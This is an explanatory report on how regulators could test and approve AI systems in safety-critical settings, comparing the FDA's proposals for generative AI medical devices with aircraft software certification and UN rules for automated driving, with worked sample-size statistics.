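The FDA is considering an approach based on how the medical profession assesses doctors. Developers would begin with benchmarking, which means running many tests outside patient care. They would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a developer would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the patient assistant.

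| Element | What testers could check |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether it refers a heart attack patient promptly, without referring everyone |
| Staying within scope | Whether it declines to advise on a baby, even when a parent insists |
| Handling uncertainty | Whether it admits doubt and defers to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether its advice follows current guidelines |
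| Gathering information | Whether it asks about a stiff neck before dismissing a headache |
| Working with quantities | Whether it notices an impossible temperature or dose |
| Communication | Whether a frightened patient can understand the advice |
| Robustness | Whether rewording the message changes the advice |
| Performance across groups | Whether it works equally well for different ages and dialects |
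| Acting as an agent | Whether it asks a person before taking a step that it can't undo |

A combined score would be a poor basis for approval, because an assistant that scored 100% on nine elements and 50% on recognising emergencies would still average 95%. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related objection to the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer developers to test particular tasks under defined conditions and report where the system is unreliable. For the patient assistant, that would include reporting how often it misses emergencies.

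Innolitics welcomes the possibility of a common test because reviewers could use it to compare products. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. A common test would therefore need the same safeguards as the shared national set described earlier.

The FDA also wants the experts who judge the answers to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The same expectation would apply to an AI grader, so a developer could not, for example, build the patient assistant on one company's model and grade it with another model from that company. An independent grader can still be inaccurate, however.

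### From benchmarks to patients

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only in real patient care. The FDA therefore describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that some devices may not need a study that follows new patients.

The least demanding option is retrospective evaluation, in which developers run the device on past patient data. It suits a device that reads retinal images, because the images are the same whichever device reads them. For the patient assistant, as for the bank's customer assistant, old conversations can test only the first answer, because what the person says next depends on that answer.

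In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care while staff record its outputs without using them. A health service with 20,000 urgent conversations a year would collect 598 in 11 days, while a small clinic network with 200 a year would need three years. For an assistant that talks with patients, shadow deployment has the same weakness as old records, because patients never see its questions and so can't answer them.

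Trained actors can answer the assistant's questions, but they may describe symptoms more clearly than real patients. Clinicians can also judge the device's work on real cases. The most rigorous option is a prospective study, which may assign patients at random to the device or usual care.

A randomised trial would need many patients to detect a difference in rare errors. Suppose nurses miss one emergency in 100 and the assistant misses one in 200. Researchers would need about 4,700 urgent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 2% of callers have an emergency, the trial would need about 470,000 callers across both groups. Researchers could shrink the trial by recruiting mainly people who report warning signs, but they would then learn less about patients who describe a heart attack as indigestion.

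### The open question of sample size

The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may not be large enough for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how developers should set sample sizes. Innolitics proposes using an AI grader for most answers and having people check a subsample. This reduces the grading work, but for rare failures, experts still have to grade almost as many answers.

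Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that makers must define acceptable performance before they can test for it, and that the FDA does not discuss how to do this when outputs vary and the product keeps changing. Lenz, who advises device companies on regulation, suggests addressing this question before risk and test methods. The zero-failure formula supports her, since calculating n requires choosing p first.

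The FDA suggests comparing a device's performance with that of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Researchers would first have to measure how well clinicians perform. If nurses miss about one emergency in 100, researchers would need about 1,500 urgent cases to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. They would also have to decide whether to compare the device with a generalist or a specialist, and whether to test it alone or together with the clinician who will use it.

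The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the groups believe those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

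Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA plans to develop a policy. Covington expects that a formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

### What a medical examination can show

The comparison with doctors is partly valid. Examiners test a medical student on a sample of cases and infer how she would handle others. The public accepts the result even though the exam doesn't cover every illness she will meet.

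How many cases they need depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates and not luck in the choice of cases. Candidates who do well on one case often do badly on the next, so a single case is unreliable. If one case has reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an examination with k similar cases:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

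If one case has a reliability of 0.15, ten cases together have a reliability of 0.64 and 23 have 0.80, which examiners often consider good enough for important decisions.

An examination with 23 cases can therefore rank candidates fairly well, but it cannot show that dangerous errors are rare. A candidate who handles 23 randomly chosen emergencies correctly could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 12% of emergencies in general. A candidate who misses one emergency in 200 has an 89% chance of handling all 23 correctly, and a candidate who misses one in 50 has a 63% chance.

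Reliability also depends on how much the candidates taking the examination differ in ability. If all were equally excellent, their scores would differ only by luck, so the reliability would be zero even though every candidate was safe. Reliability could be high in a group where half were mediocre and half were dreadful, though none of them should treat patients.

Besides passing examinations, American doctors spend at least three years in supervised residency before a specialty board certifies them, and supervisors can step in when they make a mistake. Residency still does not prove statistically that a doctor's errors are rare. If a resident sees 7,500 patients and 2% have an emergency, the resident handles 150 emergencies. Catching all 150 would rule out only miss rates above 2%.

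Much of the remaining confidence comes from experience with earlier doctors. Teachers know roughly how knowledge and judgement go together in people, so they can assume that a student who manages a complicated heart attack can probably recognise an ordinary one. Regulators have much less reason to assume this of an AI system, which may pass a difficult scenario and fail an easier one. Doctors can also ask a colleague when unsure, and may lose their licence if careless. Their mistakes mostly affect their own patients, whereas a fault in the assistant can affect a million conversations a year.

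Supporters of the FDA's approach can point out that a developer can test the assistant on thousands of cases without tiring it, and can freeze the version that passed. Researchers whom Eglovitch describes also propose supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting in addition to an examination. But the comparison with doctors does not justify a test as short as theirs, because a system that can take 598 cases in a day should take them.

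### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks at approval if developers monitored their products more closely afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells help with building such monitoring, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before approval tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

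Recall data suggest that testing before approval has limits. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports on research in the medical journal JAMA, which found that serious recalls later affected more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade. The recalled devices had no consistent characteristics that would have identified them in advance. The finding supports more monitoring after approval, but patients were already using those devices when the problems were discovered.

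At the tolerated rate, the patient assistant would miss an average of one emergency in its first 10,000 conversations, which it would hold in less than four days. It would have a 37% chance of missing none. An assistant with twice that rate would still have a 14% chance of missing none, so 10,000 conversations aren't enough to reliably tell the two apart, even if someone detects every miss. An assistant with ten times the tolerated rate would miss about ten emergencies, which would be easy to notice if someone were tracking misses.

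Missed emergencies are hard to detect. If one of those 10,000 conversations contains a missed emergency, clinicians who read a random 1% of them have a 1% chance of seeing it. If the assistant's miss rate is ten times the limit, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any of its misses. A miss may also look harmless in the transcript, as when a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, thanks the assistant and leaves. To find that miss, the developer would have to follow up with patients or compare the conversations with hospital records. If these checks found only half of the misses, reviewers would need about twice as many clean conversations, just as testers do when a grader overlooks half.

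Thorough monitoring can work quickly for a busy product. If clinicians read every conversation on the day it happened and followed up the doubtful ones, they would see the first miss by an assistant whose miss rate was ten times the limit after about 1,000 conversations on average, or about nine hours. Collecting 598 urgent conversations would take 11 days and mean reading about 29,900 conversations. At one minute each and $100 an hour, that would cost about $50,000, somewhat less than the $65,800 for a test with invented scenarios and expert grading. Real conversations are also better evidence than invented scenarios, but real patients suffer from any failures.

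The FDA could reduce that risk by requiring a nurse to approve each answer during the first weeks. This would slow the replies, and a nurse who has approved hundreds of good answers may stop reading carefully. Still, this requirement would provide real conversations without leaving patients to rely on the assistant alone.

The safety of the trade also depends on enforcement. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed some questions to be settled with data collected after approval, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to approve devices on that basis. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. According to MedTech Dive, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements in an earlier consultation. It warned against duplicating existing quality rules and preferred a risk-based approach. Developers who want less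 testing before approval may therefore not accept much more monitoring in return.

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO, where companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a separate proposal to exempt some image-reading software from premarket review and make monitoring a condition of its sale. Monitoring should be easier for this software than for the patient assistant, because a radiologist can compare the software's reading with the image.

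### Changes agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get future changes approved along with the original device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them.

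These plans are a good place to set the number of scenarios for a particular product. The plan for the patient assistant might allow a new language model only if it missed none of 598 new urgent scenarios and passed a separate set for each important illness. The plan should also limit how many versions the developer may submit.

It is harder for device makers to plan for changes by the supplier of the underlying model, who may alter it without their agreement. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes, and Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night. At the unit costs assumed earlier, running 598 old scenarios with an AI grader would cost about $90 a night, or $33,000 a year. The test would reveal a large change quickly. But if an update made the assistant miss every case of an illness that accounts for 0.3% of emergencies, a set of 598 random scenarios would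 have a 17% chance of containing no such case.

The FDA is also considering a voluntary confidential file in which a model supplier could describe its training data, known medical failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission, but they would still have to show that their own product was safe. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how gel capsule makers can give the FDA confidential information about ingredients that a drug company uses. The FDA concedes that model suppliers may have little incentive to take part.

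### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software in a higher risk class when a wrong decision based on its output could cause more serious harm. For all but the lowest class, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the maker's evidence. The maker must specify and justify how much clinical evidence its device needs, as the regulation does not set a sample size, and neither does the FDA. Makers must also keep collecting evidence after release.

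The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the initial assessment do not require a new one. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to decide what evidence they should provide for a new kind of AI device. In 2023 the agency joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited to specific changes and backed by evidence, but each maker and its regulator decide how many test cases are needed.

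## How aircraft and driverless vehicles are approved

Aviation authorities allow catastrophic failures far less often than the patient assistant is allowed to miss emergencies. They set numerical limits for failures of an aircraft's systems, but for software they rely on disciplined engineering to keep errors out, rather than on a count of passed tests. Neural networks undermine this approach because nobody writes down how they reach their answers. Regulators of driverless vehicles have the same problem in much busier surroundings. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted rules for these vehicles that combine several kinds of evidence.

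### One catastrophe in a billion hours

For a catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a broader objective of fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition gets a hundredth of the total:

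(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 conditions is a round assumption. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average one fatal accident every two million hours.

Engineers meet the limit mainly through the design of the whole system. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an advisory document on system safety that the agency has since revised, says that no single failure should prevent a safe flight and landing, and that one fail-safe technique is seldom enough.

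This arithmetic doesn't work for software errors, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Testing can't replace it either, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore assign software a development assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), more severe effects require a more demanding level, although a backup elsewhere in the system can lower it. The last column of the table gives the number of objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

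| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated average per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | No calculation required | D | 26 |

Under DO-178C, reaching a level does not establish how often software fails. Engineers develop and check level A programs with the greatest care, but nobody has measured whether they fail less than once in a billion hours.

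### From requirement to code

Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots if it descends below 1,000 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, such as how often the program reads the altitude, and programmers write code for each. Testers then check each requirement, for example by testing the warning at 1,001, 1,000 and 999 feet. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace the code back to the requirements, so that they can spot any line that has no requirement and may be an error.

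At level A, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. A decision with five yes-or-no conditions has 32 combinations, but as few as six tests can be enough. The number of tests therefore depends on the program's requirements and structure, so no single number would suit both a simple warning light and a flight control computer.

Careful development doesn't make a system safe if its requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that worked as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had tested the unintended nose-down movement in a simulator, but US accident investigators found that it had not simulated the sensor fault behind the movement, which also set off several alarms at once. A scenario that began with the faulty sensor would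 have tested Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

### Where learned behaviour breaks the chain

A network that recognises runways in camera images might have a million adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set automatically during training. No engineer can point to the weights that make it recognise a runway in rain. In a presentation on their planned standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE say the gap in current certification is that the machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

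Running every line of the network's code reveals little, because a single image may be enough to run them all. The requirements are also incomplete. Engineers can require the network to find a runway from three miles away, but they can't list everything that makes a patch of ground look like a runway, so the training images have to supply the rest.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three ways a learned function can differ from the right one. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right function (approximation error), the training data may be a poor sample of real conditions (estimation error), or training may fail to find the best weights (optimisation error). Poor sampling is the hardest for testers to notice. If the developer collected no images of snow-covered runways, the test set will probably lack them too, and the network will pass without being tested on them.

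### Europe's proposals for learned systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years adapting certification to AI, but its rules are not yet complete. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, gives developers a first set of objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA does not regard these objectives as definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), AI based on explicit rules and knowledge, and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

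The 2025 proposal sets out a general framework but does not yet write it into the rules for each part of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says a second proposal is meant to do that, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that it would come in 2026. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it summarised its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

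EASA's approach starts from the conditions of use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions that apply to the AI component. For a landing aid, the operational domain might include landings in light rain, while the operational design domain would also specify the camera's exposure and how many drops may be on the lens. A car maker would use "operational design domain" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, so a regulator comparing the two industries has to check which meaning applies.

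The developer then has to provide learning assurance, which is evidence that people have found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the component to perform as required. This adds to the traditional development process stages for managing data, training the model and checking the result. The test data must be complete, covering the whole design domain, and representative, reflecting how often conditions occur in use. If day and night were the only categories, a set of 10,000 landing images with one taken at night would be complete but not representative of an airline that makes a fifth of its landings in the dark.

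EASA sets no sample size for completeness or representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that EASA asks for "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" without settling how a developer should demonstrate it. Werner and colleagues likewise note that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives.

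EASA's objectives also include a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. A simple statistical bound shows why this is hard. Let N be the number of different networks that training could have produced, ε the largest acceptable gap between the two error rates, and δ the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The number of independent training examples has to satisfy:

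n ≥ [ln N + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. To be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate for all of them, the developer would need about 111 billion examples. If testers instead try only the finished network on fresh data, about 18,400 examples are enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA accepts that theoretical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. In the proposed Issue 03, the agency separates the estimate made in advance from the one made afterwards. With 18,400 examples, even the later estimate is accurate only to within one percentage point, a margin a thousand times larger than the one-in-100,000 limit for a major failure.

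EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system, and it applies the same idea to tools. An AI tool may not need its own approval if engineers check everything it produces, but it should be approved if they rely on its unchecked output in safety work. By that reasoning, a developer could more freely use an AI grader that sorts test results for experts to review than one whose grades go straight into the application.

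### The joint standard and the FAA

The detailed methods are supposed to come from a standard that SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, are writing together. The standard is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee, which has existed since 2019, hoped in August 2025 to publish the standard in June 2026, but was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

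When finished, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and only systems that stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it for components that need a level above C. This excludes any learned component whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft, unless other parts of the system reduce the danger enough to lower its level.

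The restriction to level C also makes testing practical. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred simulators running day and night could complete in about four months. The simulations would have to represent real flights, and the committee does not propose such a test as a general pass mark, but at this level statistical evidence could contribute to the decision.

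The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those that continue to learn in use, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Earlier, the agency had looked for a way to approve any technology without prescribing how engineers must develop it. Delseny and colleagues describe the three "overarching properties" it would require. Intent means that the stated functions are what the system needs, correctness means that the product carries them out under foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm.

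A network can satisfy all three in principle, but innocuity is hard to show when the network has a million weights that nobody can interpret. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to use and confidently certify these technologies.

### What the MLEAP study could measure

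EASA had hoped research would supply practical methods for judging data. Its MLEAP project ran for two years, and Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues published the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They worked on three systems. The first transcribed air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, despite noise and varied accents, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong. The second looked for dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was ACAS Xu, which steers drones away from other aircraft.

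The first two targets are averages, so a system could meet them and still make serious errors. A ten-word instruction can contain one wrong word and still meet the 10% limit, even if that word is "climb" or a digit of the altitude. In the damage search, if only one image in 100 shows damage, a system that never reports any is 99% accurate. A regulator would need separate limits for the most important words and kinds of damage.

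Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. Ideally, a method would measure each factor separately, so a developer could tell, for example, whether a weak result came from a badly defined design domain or from poor labelling. None of the methods they tested isolated even a subset of the factors. Experts had to interpret every result, and the experiments on representations of speech produced nothing useful.

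They still considered the overall results encouraging. They rejected few methods outright and recommended combining several, starting from the design domain and then using the trained model's mistakes to find gaps in the data. This is a sensible way to improve a data set, but it doesn't give regulators a basis for declaring one complete.

### A system small enough to check completely

Collision avoidance is the exception, because its inputs are few and numerical. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, uses measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to look up the best manoeuvre in a table. Engineers calculate in advance which advice gives the best result in each situation. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce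 the table.

Ordinary simulations cover such a system surprisingly badly. Stefani and colleagues divided encounters in a simplified vertical version into 100 intervals of relative altitude, 32 of the aircraft's own climb rate and 60 of the time until the two aircraft are closest, which makes 192,000 combinations. They then removed those they considered harmless. With the other aircraft in level flight, a conflict is possible only if the altitude difference is no larger than:

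h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3t)

Here h is in feet and t is the time left in seconds. The aircraft can climb or descend at 53.3 feet per second, and a separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision. With ten seconds left, altitude differences above 633 feet no longer matter. The analysis also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%.

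One encounter can pass through at most 60 of these combinations, one for each second, so covering them all would take at least 1,274 encounters. Halving all three kinds of interval would give about eight times as many combinations. The number also depends on what the engineers exclude. An aircraft that is moving away from another is safe only while it continues to do so, and a faulty network might direct it to turn back, so a test that excludes these encounters could miss that fault.

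Christensen and colleagues did better by checking every entry in the tables of two simplified systems. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right answer in a small correction table, which the system checks before running the network. They call the combination a safety net.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
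| Situations checked in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory, including corrections | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

At the speeds the researchers measured on a desktop processor, the finished systems could answer every horizontal situation in about 43 seconds and every vertical one in about 28 minutes. Testing every situation removes the need for sampling, so no confidence level is necessary. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. That would invalidate a test of the patient assistant, but it is acceptable here because the networks are meant to memorise the table.

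The guarantee holds only at the points in the table. In flight, the true distance usually falls between two points, and the system rounds it to the nearest one. An earlier study of ACAS Xu used formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network behaves for every input within a region. With the aircraft's speeds and the time to closest approach held fixed, the researchers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 regions. The networks matched the table in about 95% of them, and a safety net covered the rest. Verifying whole regions covers the values between the points, but the calculations become much harder as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools in which no tool could both handle large networks and give complete answers.

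The real systems are larger than the simplified ones, and Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the full ACAS Xu. At the speed of their horizontal system, checking them all would take under seven hours. A larger network would be slower, but a full check still looks possible. Checking every input looks impractical for language, because a 20-word message drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^80 possible forms, most of them nonsense, and no table lists the right answer to each.

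An exhaustive check that the network matches the table also doesn't show whether the table is right. If the designers made a mistake about how quickly pilots react or how other aircraft behave, a network that matches the table perfectly will repeat it. Engineers still need scenarios with slow pilots, faulty position reports and intruders that turn unexpectedly to help find such mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues describe how an earlier team arranged this kind of evidence into a safety case for certifying a version of ACAS Xu. The safety case is a diagram that links each claim to its evidence. Its central claim is that the combined system always agrees with the table. Formal verification supports this claim where the network is right, and the safety net supports it everywhere else. A reviewer can see which claim would fail if, for example, the verification software had an error. The argument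 is the researchers' own, and EASA has not approved a system based on it.

### The UN rules for automated driving

Road regulators have long relied on fixed tests. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane on motorways, specifies when an automated car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid the collision whenever the time left before impact is more than:

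v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. An inspector can test this on a track and get a clear answer. But the rule covers only one manoeuvre on one kind of road, and a car that passes may still respond wrongly to a flooded underpass.

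On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules that cover automated driving more generally and rely less on fixed pass marks. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine. They might ask who has the authority to stop a software release and whether anyone has ever done so. The manufacturer also presents a safety case. Virtual, track and road tests then check the vehicle's behaviour, and monitoring continues once it is in service.

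Each part makes up for a weakness in another. Simulation can run thousands of dangerous situations but may misrepresent the sensors. Track tests use the real car, though only in a few staged situations. Road tests include unplanned events, but rarely the most dangerous ones. The audit may show that a company is careful, but careful companies still make mistakes, some of which will appear only in service.

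Scenarios therefore remain important, mainly as evidence for individual claims in the safety case, but the number passed no longer decides the outcome. To support the claim that a car copes with roadworks, a manufacturer might argue that it recognises cones and barriers, treats a police car parked across the lane as a closed road, and stops safely if the situation is unclear. Each of these statements needs its own scenarios, and the manufacturer has to explain why the chosen number is enough, as the proposed guidance described at the start encourages.

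An authority can also use scenarios to check a manufacturer's results. Suppose the manufacturer reports 10,000 simulated scenarios and the authority repeats 50 of them, chosen at random, on a track or in an independent simulator. If 5% of the reported passes are wrong, the authority has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 40%. A small spot check can catch careless or dishonest reporting, but it can't confirm a very low failure rate.

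After release, companies can use scenarios to record what they learn. ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard, sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Delseny and colleagues explain that developers should make the group of unknown, unsafe situations as small as they reasonably can. Every unexpected event on the road gives them a chance to do so. Engineers can turn the event into a scenario, vary the traffic, weather and road layout, and run it against each new version of the software.

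The drawback of this flexibility is that the manufacturer chooses which claims to make in its safety case, so a reviewer may check every piece of evidence without noticing that a hazard such as roadworks is missing. Fixed tests leave less room for argument and make manufacturers easier to compare. As a minimum, authorities could require a small set of scenarios, such as the cut-in above, and keep the exact versions secret. They could then use the safety case for everything the set doesn't cover.

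### Waymo's average and the closed freeway

The record of the American robotaxi company Waymo shows why an authority needs both averages and scenarios. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for that distance to provide substantial evidence about them. It provides much less evidence about deaths, because by Kalra and Paddock's calculation the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single one.

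On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. A week later, it was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

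The record and the incident can both accurately describe the same system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a closure like this once in 100,000 miles, always mishandles it, and hurts someone in one of every 1,000 such cases. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would mishandle 2,700 closures and cause about three injury crashes. Those crashes would be too few to notice in the average, but the workers behind the barriers would still have good reason to object.

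The average also depends on where the cars drove. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles probably came from other roads. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a closed freeway, where vehicles travel faster and a police officer's instructions override the lane markings.

California's response fits this evidence better than approving or rejecting the whole system would. The state barred the cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where their record is strongest. Before restoring freeway access, a regulator could ask for scenarios about closures, with different barriers, lighting, police vehicles and traffic. Waymo would have to pass 299 independent scenarios drawn from realistic closures if the regulator would tolerate one mishandled closure in 100, or 2,995 if it would tolerate one in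 1,000. Most of these would have to be simulated, with enough track tests to check that the software perceives simulated police cars as it does real ones.
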